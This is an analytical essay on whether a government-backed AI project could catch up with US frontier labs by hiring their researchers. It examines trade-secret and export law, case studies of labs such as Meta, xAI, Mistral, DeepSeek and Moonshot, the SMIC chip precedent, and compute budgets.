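Studies of scientists who died suddenly avoid some of the problem of choice, because the scientists did not choose to leave. *Superstar Extinction* (2010), by Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Jialan Wang, examined the sudden, early deaths of 112 eminent life scientists. Their co-authors' output, adjusted for quality, fell by 5–8% and stayed lower. The loss was concentrated among people who worked on similar ideas and was smaller among those who had only worked nearby. A star therefore improves each collaborator's output only modestly. But academic collaborators keep their own laboratories and can still read everything the star published. A researcher who leaves a frontier lab loses access to both colleagues and the lab's written record, so the damage could well be greater.

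The strongest case for hiring comes from an earlier migration. Petra Moser, Alessandra Voena and Fabian Waldinger, in *German Jewish Émigrés and US Invention* (2014), studied chemists who fled Nazi Germany for the United States. Patenting by American inventors rose by 31% in the émigrés' fields compared with other fields of chemistry. Most of the gain came from new people entering those fields rather than from existing researchers becoming more productive. The United States had a large chemical industry for the newcomers to join, and the effect built up over many years. This is encouraging for a country that wants an AI industry in the 2040s, but the Wall Street results are probably a better guide for a project with two years to catch up.

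### Where know-how ends and theft begins

In law, a trade secret is valuable information that its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep secret. General skill and experience belong to the employee. The boundary is blurry because a formula an employee remembers can be as much a trade secret as a copied file, but recent cases show how American courts try to draw it.

In September 2025, xAI sued OpenAI after eight xAI employees left for OpenAI in quick succession. It alleged that two of them had taken source code and other confidential material. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit in February 2026, and the lawyer Tishler (2026) explains the reasoning in *XAI V. OpenAI*. Courts in many places accept the theory of inevitable disclosure, which holds that a former employee in a similar job will inevitably use the old employer's secrets, but California rejects it. Possessing a secret is not enough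 for misappropriation in California, so the old employer has to show that the new one acquired, disclosed or used it. The timing of the departures and the two accused employees' dealings with the same recruiter over an encrypted app did not show that OpenAI had encouraged any theft.

xAI tried again and lost for good on 15 June. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) reports that Lin regarded questions about a candidate's past projects as a routine part of hiring. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026), xAI also failed to show that one of the engineers, Xuechen Li, had revealed its secrets in a presentation to OpenAI during recruitment. Li still fared badly. xAI had obtained a court order that kept Li from working at OpenAI until it could confirm that its files were gone,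 and OpenAI withdrew the job offer.

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, took thousands of confidential pages about the hardware and software of its AI data centres while a young Chinese technology company was trying to recruit him. In January 2026, a jury convicted him on seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that the judge threw out the espionage counts in August but let the theft counts stand. The espionage counts required proof that Ding knew or intended that China's government would benefit. The judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

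Each theft count carried up to ten years in prison. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) reports that Ding was sentenced to one year less a day, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution. Ding has appealed. The US State Department has since sanctioned Ding's business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. Sanctions may worry an employer more than the prison sentence does, because a foreign project under sanctions would have great difficulty buying American chips.

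Apple's lawsuit against OpenAI over secret hardware designs lies between these two cases. More than 400 former Apple employees work at OpenAI. Hiring hundreds of people from a rival is legal in California, but using documents they took is not, the Stanford law professor Mark Lemley points out in Reuters' *Apple sues OpenAI, two former employees for trade secrets theft* (2026). Axios reports that Apple also accuses OpenAI of using Apple's internal codenames to draw confidential information out of applicants. In October the judge said he was "highly likely" to bar the former employees from using Apple's proprietary information, according to Claims Journal's *Apple-OpenAI Judge Says He's 'Likely' to Side With iPhone Maker* (2026). He was less receptive to Apple's request to inspect every device that might hold its secrets. OpenAI denies the theft and says that an employee who returned to Apple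 took more than a hundred of OpenAI's files.

Proving that a rival used a stolen method is especially hard in AI, because an outsider can't see which code or training recipe produced a model. Tishler lists clues a court might accept, such as an unexpected jump in capability. Redwood warns that a strong model would look suspicious if it appeared without the long training runs that normally precede one. A foreign project that did unusually well could therefore face accusations even if it had behaved properly, so it should keep dated records of its experiments.

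Working abroad may not protect a project from trade-secret claims. The main US federal trade-secret law can apply to conduct abroad if an act that furthered the theft took place in the United States, such as copying files in California before flying to Paris. European Union law also forbids trade-secret theft, though it protects employees' right to use experience and skills they gained honestly in an earlier job.

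### When a conversation is an export

Export law restricts sharing some knowledge that trade-secret law would let an employee use. Under US rules, explaining controlled technology to a foreign national counts as an export to that person's home country, even if both people are in the United States. Lawyers call this a "deemed export". US permanent residents and people with refugee or asylum status don't count as foreign for this purpose. The rules also apply abroad, so if an American engineer in Paris explains controlled US technology to a Chinese colleague, that can count as an export to China. Published information is exempt.

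What researchers can legally bring to an allied project depends largely on US export controls. Officials wrote the control lists mainly with chips, chipmaking equipment and weapons in mind, and sharing general know-how about training language models with France or Canada has not usually required a licence. In January 2025 the Biden administration added the weights of the most powerful closed models to the controls, but four months later the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. The controls are stricter for China. For example, the United States has put the Chinese AI company Zhipu on its Entity List, so anyone who passes it unpublished US technology of any kind needs a licence.

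Redwood stresses that the president can change the controls without Congress, but concedes that these powers probably wouldn't stop individuals from leaving with their own money. The US government would struggle to police what a former employee remembers. It could more easily put the project itself on a list, after which every conversation between the project's American staff and their new colleagues might require a licence.

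### Teams or individuals

A project should hire small groups who have already worked together, then hire individuals to fill the gaps. The Wall Street evidence supports this, and so does the spread of secrecy inside labs, since a lone recruit may know only one part of the old lab's work. A dozen people who ran pretraining together can check one another's memories and divide the rebuilding much as they divided the original work. Axios notes that frequent moves damage trust and shared knowledge even at established labs.

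Leicht's plan would depart from this by absorbing the staff of companies such as Mistral and Cohere "with little respect to their current institutional structures", on the grounds that those companies haven't reached the frontier. That may be right for their management, but their engineers have a working pipeline and know how to run it together, so breaking up the technical teams would throw away what the project lacks.

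Hiring a group requires some legal care. Judging by Lin's ruling, people leaving at nearly the same time proves little in California, but British courts can grant an injunction against a team that planned its exit while still employed. Recruits should bring no files, and interviewers should ask how candidates approach a problem, not how their old lab solved it.

The project should first hire engineers who run training across thousands of chips, along with people who prepare data and build evaluations. Their software takes a long time to rebuild, and everyone else depends on it. Their knowledge also goes out of date fairly slowly, since hardware will keep failing in much the same ways. Specialists in reinforcement learning are harder to time because their methods change quickly. If the project hires them two years before its main clusters open, it will pay for techniques that become outdated,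 but if it waits, the labs may have become more secretive. A reasonable compromise is to hire a few early, give them enough rented chips to stay in practice, and make most of the offers a few months before the large clusters open.

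## How labs built by hiring have fared

Stock analysts and émigré chemists provide only indirect evidence about AI. The record of AI labs that grew mainly by hiring people from stronger labs is more direct evidence. The Epoch Capabilities Index and the Intelligence Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis show how close these labs came to the frontier. Artificial Analysis changes the scale of its index from time to time. Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 scored 54 in August 2026, according to Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.2* (2026), but Artificial Analysis (2026) gave the same model 57 in September. Gaps on that index are therefore meaningful only when both scores come from the same article.

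### Meta and xAI

In the spring of 2025 Meta had plenty of chips but a weak model. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had said that by the end of 2024 the company would own computing power equal to 600,000 of Nvidia's H100 processors. Llama 4, released in April 2025, was widely seen as a disappointment. In June Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of the data company Scale AI, whose founder, Alexandr Wang, joined Meta to run a new unit, Meta Superintelligence Labs. Meta also began making the enormous offers that Leicht uses as a benchmark for senior pay. Of the first eleven researchers Zuckerberg named, seven came from OpenAI and most of the others from Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

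Meta's case is about as close as the field gets to an experiment in which a company changes its researchers and keeps everything else. By Meta's account, reported in Fortune (2026), the team spent nine months rebuilding its training software, network design and data selection from scratch. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* presented the first model in April 2026. Epoch AI scored it at 155.1, a level the leaders had passed in February, so on that measure Meta was only about two months behind. The gap was wider on practical work. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Muse Spark 1,427 on a test of realistic office tasks, against 1,676 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 1,648 for a mid-sized Claude model. Muse Spark also trailed on a hard coding test.

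Six months later Meta said it had reached the frontier. Its *Muse Wonder* (2026) dates the start of the overhaul to fourteen months before the release, which came about fifteen months after the first hires. Chen (2026), in *Meta Muse Wonder Full Ties Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AI*, reports a score of 56 on the Intelligence Index, two points below Claude Opus 5.5 and three above GPT-6 Astra. But Mantell and Stewart list Astra as joint first on Epoch's scale that same month, so it is generous to call Meta level with OpenAI. Forlini (2026), in *Meta’s Muse models reach the AI frontier*, notes that Vals, an outside testing company, ranked Muse Wonder first in the world on cybersecurity tasks. By November new models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all ranked ahead of Muse Wonder.

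Meta says the new methods reach Llama 4 Maverick's capabilities with less than a tenth of the computing power, but the hires can be credited with at most part of that saving. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimate that the whole field's methods improve about 2.8-fold in a year, which would leave a factor of three or four to explain. Some of that must come from how poor Llama 4 was. Still, the hires seem to have made a difference, since Meta had the chips before they arrived and the old team had not used them well.

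But Meta was also spending more. Forlini puts its planned capital spending for 2026 at $145 billion, double the 2025 figure. Leicht's whole coalition would spend about half as much per year on chips and data centres. Meta also uses its chips for advertising and social media, so the comparison somewhat overstates its AI spending. But Meta trained Muse Wonder in a data centre that draws around a gigawatt, and no foreign project would start with anything comparable.

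xAI is a closer match in one respect, because it began with nothing. Elon Musk set it up in March 2023 with eleven co-founders, most of them from Google, DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft. Its first model, Grok-1, came out that November and was well behind. The company caught up after it built a data centre in Memphis, where it installed 100,000 Nvidia chips in 122 days and then doubled the number. Grok 4, in July 2025, scored 147.4 on Epoch's index, a hair above OpenAI's o3. So xAI drew level 28 months after it started, and stayed level for about a month, until GPT-5 came out.

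Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 5 × 10²⁶ operations and training GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10²⁵, though it labels these estimates speculative. If they are anywhere near right, xAI used more than seven times as much computing power as OpenAI and got a slightly weaker model. A lab can apparently make up for a shortage of know-how by using far more chips.

All eleven of Musk's co-founders at xAI had reportedly left by the end of March 2026, and Musk said that month that the company had not been built properly the first time and was being rebuilt. Grok 4.6 still tied with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in September, at 61 on the Intelligence Index, five points behind the leader. A lab depends much less on its founders once it has chips, working software and the means to hire replacements, though losing the founders before then would probably be fatal.

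### Mistral and the newer European labs

Mistral had the researchers it needed but not enough chips. Its founders, Arthur Mensch, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, had already worked on large language models for their old employers, and several researchers who had worked on Meta's first Llama model followed them. They raised €105 million within weeks and released a good small model in September 2023, five months after founding the company. In February 2024 they released Mistral Large, which Mistral itself ranked second to GPT-4, then eleven months old.

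Mistral started well but has not closed the remaining gap with the best US models. Epoch AI gives Mistral Medium 3, released in May 2025, a score of 134.9. The best US models had passed that level roughly seven months earlier, and o3 was already 12 points higher. Mistral's score is unusually uncertain, with a plausible range of 125 to 136, so the true lag could be much longer. In December 2025 Mistral released its largest model, Mistral Large 3, which it had trained on 3,000 Nvidia H200 chips, while xAI had about 200,000 chips of a similar generation.

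DeepSeek's results make it hard to attribute Mistral's lag to chips alone. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 chips that Nvidia had weakened for the Chinese market, and its R1 model scored 139.3 in January 2025, four points above Mistral's score in May. DeepSeek did have more chips for experiments than that one cluster suggests, since the hedge fund behind it had bought 10,000 older Nvidia processors. Even so, Mistral's small budget better explains why it trails OpenAI than why it trailed DeepSeek. Mistral also chose to spend effort on custom work for European companies and governments, which brings in revenue but doesn't improve the next model much.

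The newer European labs are too young to judge, and most are attempting something other than a frontier language model. Yann LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 to found Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI Labs) in Paris with several former colleagues. He thinks language models are a dead end and wants to build systems that learn how the physical world behaves. AMI Labs raised just over $1 billion in March 2026, when it had no product, and its chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, warned that commercial uses could take years. David Silver, who led much of DeepMind's work on reinforcement learning, raised a similar sum in London for Ineffable Intelligence, also before releasing a model. Both companies show that a famous researcher can raise about a billion dollars in Europe on reputation, but not that one can build a frontier model there.

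H Company, another Paris start-up, raised $220 million in 2024 with five founders, four of them from DeepMind. Three of those four left within about three months over what the company called operational differences. It has since released small models that operate a computer's screen and mouse, which are useful but fall far short of what the founding team seemed to promise.

### Returnees and home-grown teams in China

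Some Chinese labs are led by people hired from the United States, while others hardly needed such hires. ByteDance recruited Wu Yonghui early in 2025, after some 17 years at Google, to lead basic research in its Seed unit. A year later it released Seed 2.0, which it said matched GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, models two to three months old at the time. Tencent hired Yao Shunyu, a young OpenAI researcher known for work on AI agents, in the second half of 2025 and made Yao chief AI scientist that December. It released its first large model under Yao, a preview of Hy3, in April 2026. According to ChinaTechNews, Tencent merged its language and multimodal teams into one department under Yao in July. The head of one of the old teams then began to leave, and a chief research scientist resigned after less than nine months.

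Both companies are rich by Chinese standards. ByteDance planned to invest about 160 billion yuan ($23 billion) in 2026, much of it in AI processors. But the only Chinese model on Artificial Analysis's August list of frontier models was Kimi K3, from Moonshot, a much smaller company.

Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, is a returnee but hardly a hire from a frontier lab. The Straits Times' *Why the US is losing Chinese AI stars* (2026) says that Yang interned at Google and Meta and went straight back to China after finishing a doctorate in 2019, four years before founding Moonshot. Yang brought home a research education and some well-known papers on language models, all from before ChatGPT, and so could not have taught anyone at Moonshot how OpenAI trained GPT-4.

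Moonshot's models have improved fast. Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on Epoch's index in April 2026, about five months behind the leaders, and K3, released in July, did better. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) describes the shock in Silicon Valley, where people had relied on estimates that China was six to twelve months behind. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) rated K3 about equal to GPT-5.5, which was then three months old, and ranked it second to Claude Fable 5 on a private test of office work. On that test, K3 took nearly an hour per task and cost more to run than Claude Opus 4.8.

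The headline that Moonshot had drawn level was premature. In August K3 was four points behind the best model on the Intelligence Index. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reports that K3's successor was 11 or 12 points behind by December. The scale changed, so we can't say exactly how much the gap grew, but the lab doesn't appear to have caught up. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen. A single good release can fall at the short end of that range without changing the average.

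DeepSeek is the strongest evidence that US experience is not essential. *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI’s Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Johnston and Zegart, 2025) traced the careers of the people who wrote the company's papers. Over half had trained entirely in China. Only 24% had any US affiliation, and 63% of those had spent just one year there. But the 31 people the paper calls the key team were established researchers, averaging more than 1,500 citations each. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, preferred able young graduates of Chinese universities to people with long experience, and gave them chips and time.

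In December 2025 DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 146.5, within a point of Grok 4, after training with less than 1% of Grok 4's estimated computing power. It came out five months after Grok 4, so DeepSeek could draw on everything published in between. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and a third Chinese lab, MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with Claude. If the accusation is right, some of the labs' apparent research skill is distillation. I would be surprised if distillation explained most of it, since many other companies could have copied the same outputs and did not produce models as good.

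The two Chinese labs that have come closest, Moonshot and DeepSeek, have also had far fewer departures than the big companies, according to a recruiter quoted by ChinaTechNews. This fits the evidence that teams carry knowledge better than individuals do, though people may simply stay where the work is going well. Money is a poor predictor of which labs come closest. In an earlier issue of *The Epoch Brief*, Stewart (2026) puts the annualised revenue of Moonshot and DeepSeek at about $1 billion each, against $4 billion for ByteDance's AI business and $40 billion for OpenAI.

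### The cases side by side

In the table, gaps in months come from the Epoch index or from release dates, and gaps in points come from the Intelligence Index. Months and points can't be converted into each other.

| Lab | Main hires | Computing power | Time from hiring or founding to the model named | Earlier gap | Latest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic staff, 2025 | $145 billion planned capital spending in 2026 | 15 months (Muse Wonder) | 2 months (April 2026) | 2 points (October 2026) |
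| xAI | Google, DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft staff, 2023 | About 200,000 chips in 2025 | 28 months (Grok 4) | None (July 2025) | 5 points (September 2026) |
| Mistral | DeepMind and Meta staff, 2023 | 3,000 chips for its largest 2025 model | 25 months (Medium 3) | Over 11 months (February 2024) | About 7 months (May 2025) |
| ByteDance | Wu Yonghui from Google, 2025 | $23 billion planned investment in 2026 | 12 months (Seed 2.0) | 2–3 months, by its own account (February 2026) | Not on the August 2026 list of frontier models |
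| Tencent | Yao Shunyu from OpenAI, 2025 | Large, but short of advanced chips | About 7 months (Hy3 preview) | Unclear | Not on the August 2026 list |
| Moonshot | Founder with a US doctorate, 2023 | About 1% of Grok 4's training compute, for Kimi K2.5 | 40 months (Kimi K3) | 5 months (April 2026) | 11–12 points (December 2026) |
| DeepSeek | Mostly researchers trained in China, 2023 | Under 1% of Grok 4's training compute, for V3.2 | 18 months (R1) | 4 months (January 2025) | About 7 months (December 2025) |
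| AMI Labs | Yann LeCun and others from Meta, 2025–26 | About $1 billion raised | No comparable model | – | – |

### Liang Mong-song and the missing machine

An older case from the chip industry tested how far skilled people can get without the best tools. Liang Mong-song spent 17 years at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips. Liang left in 2009 after losing out on a promotion and joined Samsung two years later. Samsung was then behind TSMC. Chip generations are named in nanometres, with smaller numbers for denser chips, and Samsung skipped one to begin mass production at 14 nanometres around the start of 2015. It did so some months before TSMC had its equivalent ready, and won part of Apple's order for iPhone processors. TSMC sued, but Taiwan's Supreme Court only ruled in August 2015, months after Samsung had begun production. The court barred Liang from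 working for Samsung until the end of that year.

In October 2017 Liang became joint chief executive of SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, which was struggling to make 28-nanometre chips reliably. Two years later SMIC began mass-producing 14-nanometre chips. In a resignation letter of December 2020, which he later in effect withdrew, Liang wrote that a team of more than 2,000 had developed five generations of chip technology, from 28 to 7 nanometres, in about three years, and that other companies would have needed ten or more. He added that work on the next generations was waiting for one machine.

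Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machine, which prints circuit patterns using extreme-ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. The older machines use 193-nanometre light. SMIC had ordered an extreme-ultraviolet machine in 2018, but under American pressure the Dutch government never let ASML deliver it. Engineers can get finer patterns out of the older machines by printing each layer in several passes, but every pass adds cost and another chance of misalignment.

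SMIC's lag behind the leading chipmaker first shrank, then grew. At 14 nanometres it was almost five years behind Samsung. At 7 nanometres it was just over three years behind TSMC. The analysis firm TechInsights found SMIC's 7-nanometre process in a bitcoin-mining chip that had shipped from 2021. Liang's team was catching up, though TSMC's own first 7-nanometre process did not use the new machines either. TSMC adopted them soon afterwards and went to 5 nanometres in 2020. SMIC's closest equivalent appeared more than five years later, in a Huawei phone in late 2025, and TechInsights judged it less dense than a true 5-nanometre process. In early 2024 the Financial Times reported that SMIC charged 40–50% more than TSMC for its most advanced processes, and that its share of usable chips was less than a third of TSMC's.

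Liang overtook the industry leader while working at Samsung, which had the best equipment, but stalled at SMIC, which didn't. The comparison is imperfect because Samsung was already a strong manufacturer when he arrived and SMIC wasn't. Still, the timing of the stall fits the missing machine much better than any loss of skill.

A lab without coding agents probably doesn't face the same kind of limit as SMIC did without extreme-ultraviolet machines. The wavelength of light sets a physical limit that no number of engineers can remove, whereas a programmer without an agent can write any program the agent would have written, given time. There is also no second-best supplier of extreme-ultraviolet machines, while open-weight models can already do some of an agent's work. Lacking the best agents is therefore more likely to slow every week of work than to stop it. The software case is worse in another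 respect, because a lab's agents help build the next model, which becomes the next agent, whereas ASML's machine did not help TSMC invent a better machine. A follower that works more slowly every month than rivals whose tools keep improving could fall steadily behind without ever reaching a hard limit. SMIC also had a captive customer in Huawei, which couldn't buy from TSMC, whereas a mediocre AI model has to compete with free ones.

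The AI chip is the closer parallel to SMIC's machine, because it is physical, comes from very few suppliers and is subject to the same kind of export controls.

### How much the cases prove

Eight labs and one chipmaker are a small sample, and most of them changed their staff and their budgets at the same time. Meta doubled its capital spending in the year after its hiring spree, and xAI's best model came after its biggest data centre. Nobody can tell from these records what either company would have achieved with the same people and half the chips.

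Any count that starts with today's well-known labs will also make hiring look more reliable than it is, because it leaves out the labs that failed. Inflection, founded in California in 2022 by Mustafa Suleyman of DeepMind and others, raised $1.3 billion and built a model it described as close to GPT-4. It lost most of its staff to Microsoft in March 2024 because it had no business to pay for the next model. Germany's Aleph Alpha, once a hope for European AI, stopped competing on large models later that year.

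Subject to those cautions, Meta is the best evidence that talent can be decisive. It had the chips but failed with them, then changed the people and got close to the frontier within a year. Moonshot is further evidence, since it built a better model than ByteDance and Tencent with less money. DeepSeek also suggests that talent matters, but it weakens the case for importing it, because its researchers mostly trained in China. Canada and France could not easily do the same, since they have far fewer home-trained researchers to draw on than China does.

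Mistral and SMIC are evidence that hiring is not enough. Both had people who had done the work before and made quick early progress, but then stayed months or years behind leaders with better equipment. xAI is also evidence of this, because it was less efficient than OpenAI despite an excellent founding team, caught up by buying chips, and kept its place after the team left. None of the eight labs reached the frontier with hired talent without also having a very large stock of chips.

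The dates also cast doubt on Leicht's schedule for the moonshot, which allows about two years from launch to a frontier model. Meta was faster than that, but it already had data centres, thousands of engineers and a training pipeline, however flawed. xAI started from scratch, as a foreign project would, and took 28 months, even though Musk could decide everything himself and no government was trying to stop it. Leicht's schedule would require a coalition of a dozen treasuries to work faster than xAI did.

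## The chips that hiring does not supply

Researchers hired from a US lab will bring plenty of ideas about what to try next, but many will be wrong, and they need experiments to find out which. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, describes a simple division of labour in which people think of ideas and write code to test them, and chips run the tests. Without chips, researchers can't learn which of their ideas work, however good their judgement is.

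### Where a lab's computing power goes

Experiments cost a lab much more than the runs that produce its finished models. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, with less than a tenth going to the final training runs of released models. The rest paid for trials at various sizes, synthetic training data and models that were never released. To check whether OpenAI was unusual, they compared the research spending that two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Zhipu, disclosed before listing in Hong Kong with what the companies' published models would have cost to train.

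Labs also need chips to serve customers. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent $1.8 billion on this in 2024. By 2025 OpenAI was splitting its computing power about evenly between research and customers, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Anthropic devotes a larger share to research, judging by the stock-market filing described in Downing's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026).

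| Company and period | Research compute | Final runs as a share of research compute | Serving customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $1.8 billion |
| OpenAI, 2025 | About half the total | – | About half the total |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | Most of $8.9 billion | – | Less than a third |
| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | – |
| Zhipu, July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | – |

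The percentages are shares of spending. Chips sit idle more often during experiments than during a final run, so experiments account for a somewhat smaller share of the calculations than of the spending.

Recruits who remember which ideas failed could help a project skip some of these experiments. A company that follows the leaders can also skip some, which should let it put a larger share into final runs. MiniMax did put in a larger share, although its figure falls to about 12% without its video models. Zhipu's share was close to OpenAI's. Three companies are too few, and the margins of error too wide, to show whether followers generally put a larger share into final runs. Recruits can only help a project skip experiments that their old lab had finished before they left.

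Agents also need chips. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that AI-driven research used about 12% of the company's research compute in one week of July.

### Ideas that pay off only at scale

A lab short of chips can still test its ideas on small models, as every lab does first. But some innovations do little in a small training run, or even make it worse, and become valuable only in larger ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, calls these innovations scale-dependent.

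The Transformer, the network design behind almost all of today's language models, is an example. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* discusses experiments that compared it with its predecessor, the LSTM. Switching to the Transformer helped as much as having 6 times the computing power in runs of about 10¹⁵ operations, and 28 times in runs of 10¹⁷. Extrapolating to the size of run for which Google introduced the design in 2017 gives a factor of about 91. A team with enough chips for only the smallest of these runs would have underestimated the Transformer's benefit at Google's scale by a factor of about 15. If the idea had been less effective, the team might have seen no gain at all and dropped it.

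Recruits help with innovations of this kind that they saw succeed at full size in their old lab, but somebody still has to test new ones at scale.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) asks whether a lab with a tenth of the leaders' compute could keep up by being clever. Better research is unlikely to be enough, because the richest labs also hire many of the best people, and both the Transformer and reasoning models came from labs with a great deal of compute. Copying the leaders' methods helps, but the leaders copy too. Even a follower that understood a new method on the day of its release might need another three months to train a model with it.

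Distillation is followers' biggest advantage. The essay offers what it calls a weak guess that distillation cuts the compute they need several-fold, though probably not tenfold. DeepSeek's R1 is a possible counterexample, since Epoch AI estimates that it took about a tenth as many operations as OpenAI's o1, but the figure for o1 is speculative. If the United States cut off a project's access to the best American models, the project would lose this advantage and keep only the two weaker ones.

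### What Leicht would buy

To estimate the chip budget, Leicht assumes that the moonshot needs about as much computing power as one major US lab has already scheduled. It would serve fewer customers than that lab but might do more research. This comes to at least three million Nvidia Blackwell chips over four years, drawing 5–6 gigawatts with their supporting equipment. Leicht prices the chips and reasonably secure buildings at $275–300 billion, or $92,000–100,000 per chip. That is more than the big American companies pay, because the project would lack experience and be buying in a crowded market. Leicht claims no expertise in chips or data centres.

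Epoch AI measures computing power in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that could do the same work. A Blackwell chip does the work of roughly two and a half H100s, so Leicht's three million would equal about seven million H100s. Epoch AI also estimates that the whole world has around 20 million H100-equivalents.

| | Approximate H100-equivalents | Power |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, end of 2025 | 1.7 million (range 1.3–2.2 million) | 1.9 GW |
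| Google DeepMind, end of 2025 | 1.6 million (1.0–2.5 million) | – |
| Anthropic, end of 2025 | 1.2 million (0.8–1.7 million) | – |
| Leicht's project, after one year of even deliveries | 1.8 million | 1.3–1.5 GW |
| Leicht's project, complete | 7 million | 5–6 GW |

The first year's deliveries would give the project about as much computing power as OpenAI had at the end of 2025. But OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025, and at that rate it would reach seven million H100-equivalents around the end of 2026. A coalition that started now would not reach that level until about 2030. It could use nearly all its chips for research, which might make up for having half as much computing power.

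Europe's public supercomputers had about 57,000 accelerators in March 2026, by Leicht's count, or 2% of the three million the project needs. They are spread over several countries, and many are older than Blackwell. The EU plans to build large new centres called AI gigafactories, which Leicht did not expect to operate before 2028. In November the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, said that Europe planned seven of them for about €30 billion, according to Xinhua's *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness* (2026). At Leicht's prices, that would buy around 360,000 chips, an eighth of what the project needs. The €30 billion is also less than one US lab spends on compute in a year. Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* finds that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026. Downing reports that Anthropic has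 also signed chip contracts worth about $800 billion.

The project could start on rented chips while it built its own data centres, and Leicht sets aside $25 billion for renting them and taking over public supercomputers. Chips are available to rent because the frontier labs use less than half of the world's AI compute. But Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month for xAI's Colossus cluster in Memphis, and at that price the whole $25 billion would rent one such cluster for 20 months. Leicht thinks the project would move smoothly from rented chips to more research compute than a major frontier lab has. That might have been true of the labs of 2025, but it looks optimistic given how fast they are growing.

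### Why the final run can be small

Anthropic has recently published evidence that seems to point the other way. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that better algorithms have been the main source of growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took far fewer. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an account of the article by the Chinese technology site 机器之心, adds that Kaplan thinks a lab might be able to stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10²⁶ operations in a single training run.

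A mid-sized country could afford a training run of 10²⁶ operations. The run would take about 112 million H100-hours if the chips worked at a quarter of their peak speed, which is within the range Denain and Wu assume for pretraining. At $1.50–3 an hour, that would cost $170–340 million. Reinforcement learning uses chips less efficiently, so the actual cost would be higher. Germany's Jupiter, Europe's largest public supercomputer, has about 24,000 chips of roughly this class and could finish the run in six or seven months.

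Anthropic could have done the run in four days with the chips it was using at the end of 2025. If the run cost $250 million, it would account for less than 3% of the company's compute bill for the first half of 2026, and ten such runs would account for less than 30%. Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all use a lot of it.

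The better algorithms come out of those experiments. A pill can cost a few cents to make after trials that cost a billion dollars. Similarly, each improvement a lab finds reduces the compute needed for its next final run, but that run's operation count doesn't include the experiments that led to the improvement. Epoch AI noticed the same pattern at OpenAI, where training runs stopped growing for a while but the data centres kept growing.

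Kaplan's statement also covers only most of the year's models. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, an online discussion of the figures, points out that the largest Claude models could have used more than 10²⁶ operations. Other labs may also still depend on big runs. Our World in Data estimates that GPT-6 Astra used 9.4 × 10²⁶ operations, over nine times the level Kaplan mentions.

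Kaplan's figures are about the best support available for the view that talent is enough for a foreign project. If a team left Anthropic with a good memory of how it trained a recent model, it might be able to produce something similar on a cluster that a single European government could pay for. It could probably do so only once, because for the next model it would have to find its own improvements at a lab that could run far fewer experiments than the one it left. The figures are therefore much more encouraging for a fast follower than for a project that wants to lead.

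### How Washington can withhold chips

Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the world's AI chips, so the US government can easily restrict their sale. The Commerce Department can require a licence for each export and then refuse it. The controls also cover many chips made abroad with American technology, so manufacturing in Taiwan doesn't exempt them. Switching suppliers wouldn't help much, because the main alternatives, from AMD, Google and Amazon, are also American designs.

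The short-lived Biden rule on model weights was a warning to allies, because it would also have limited how many advanced chips most countries could buy, including several EU members such as Poland.

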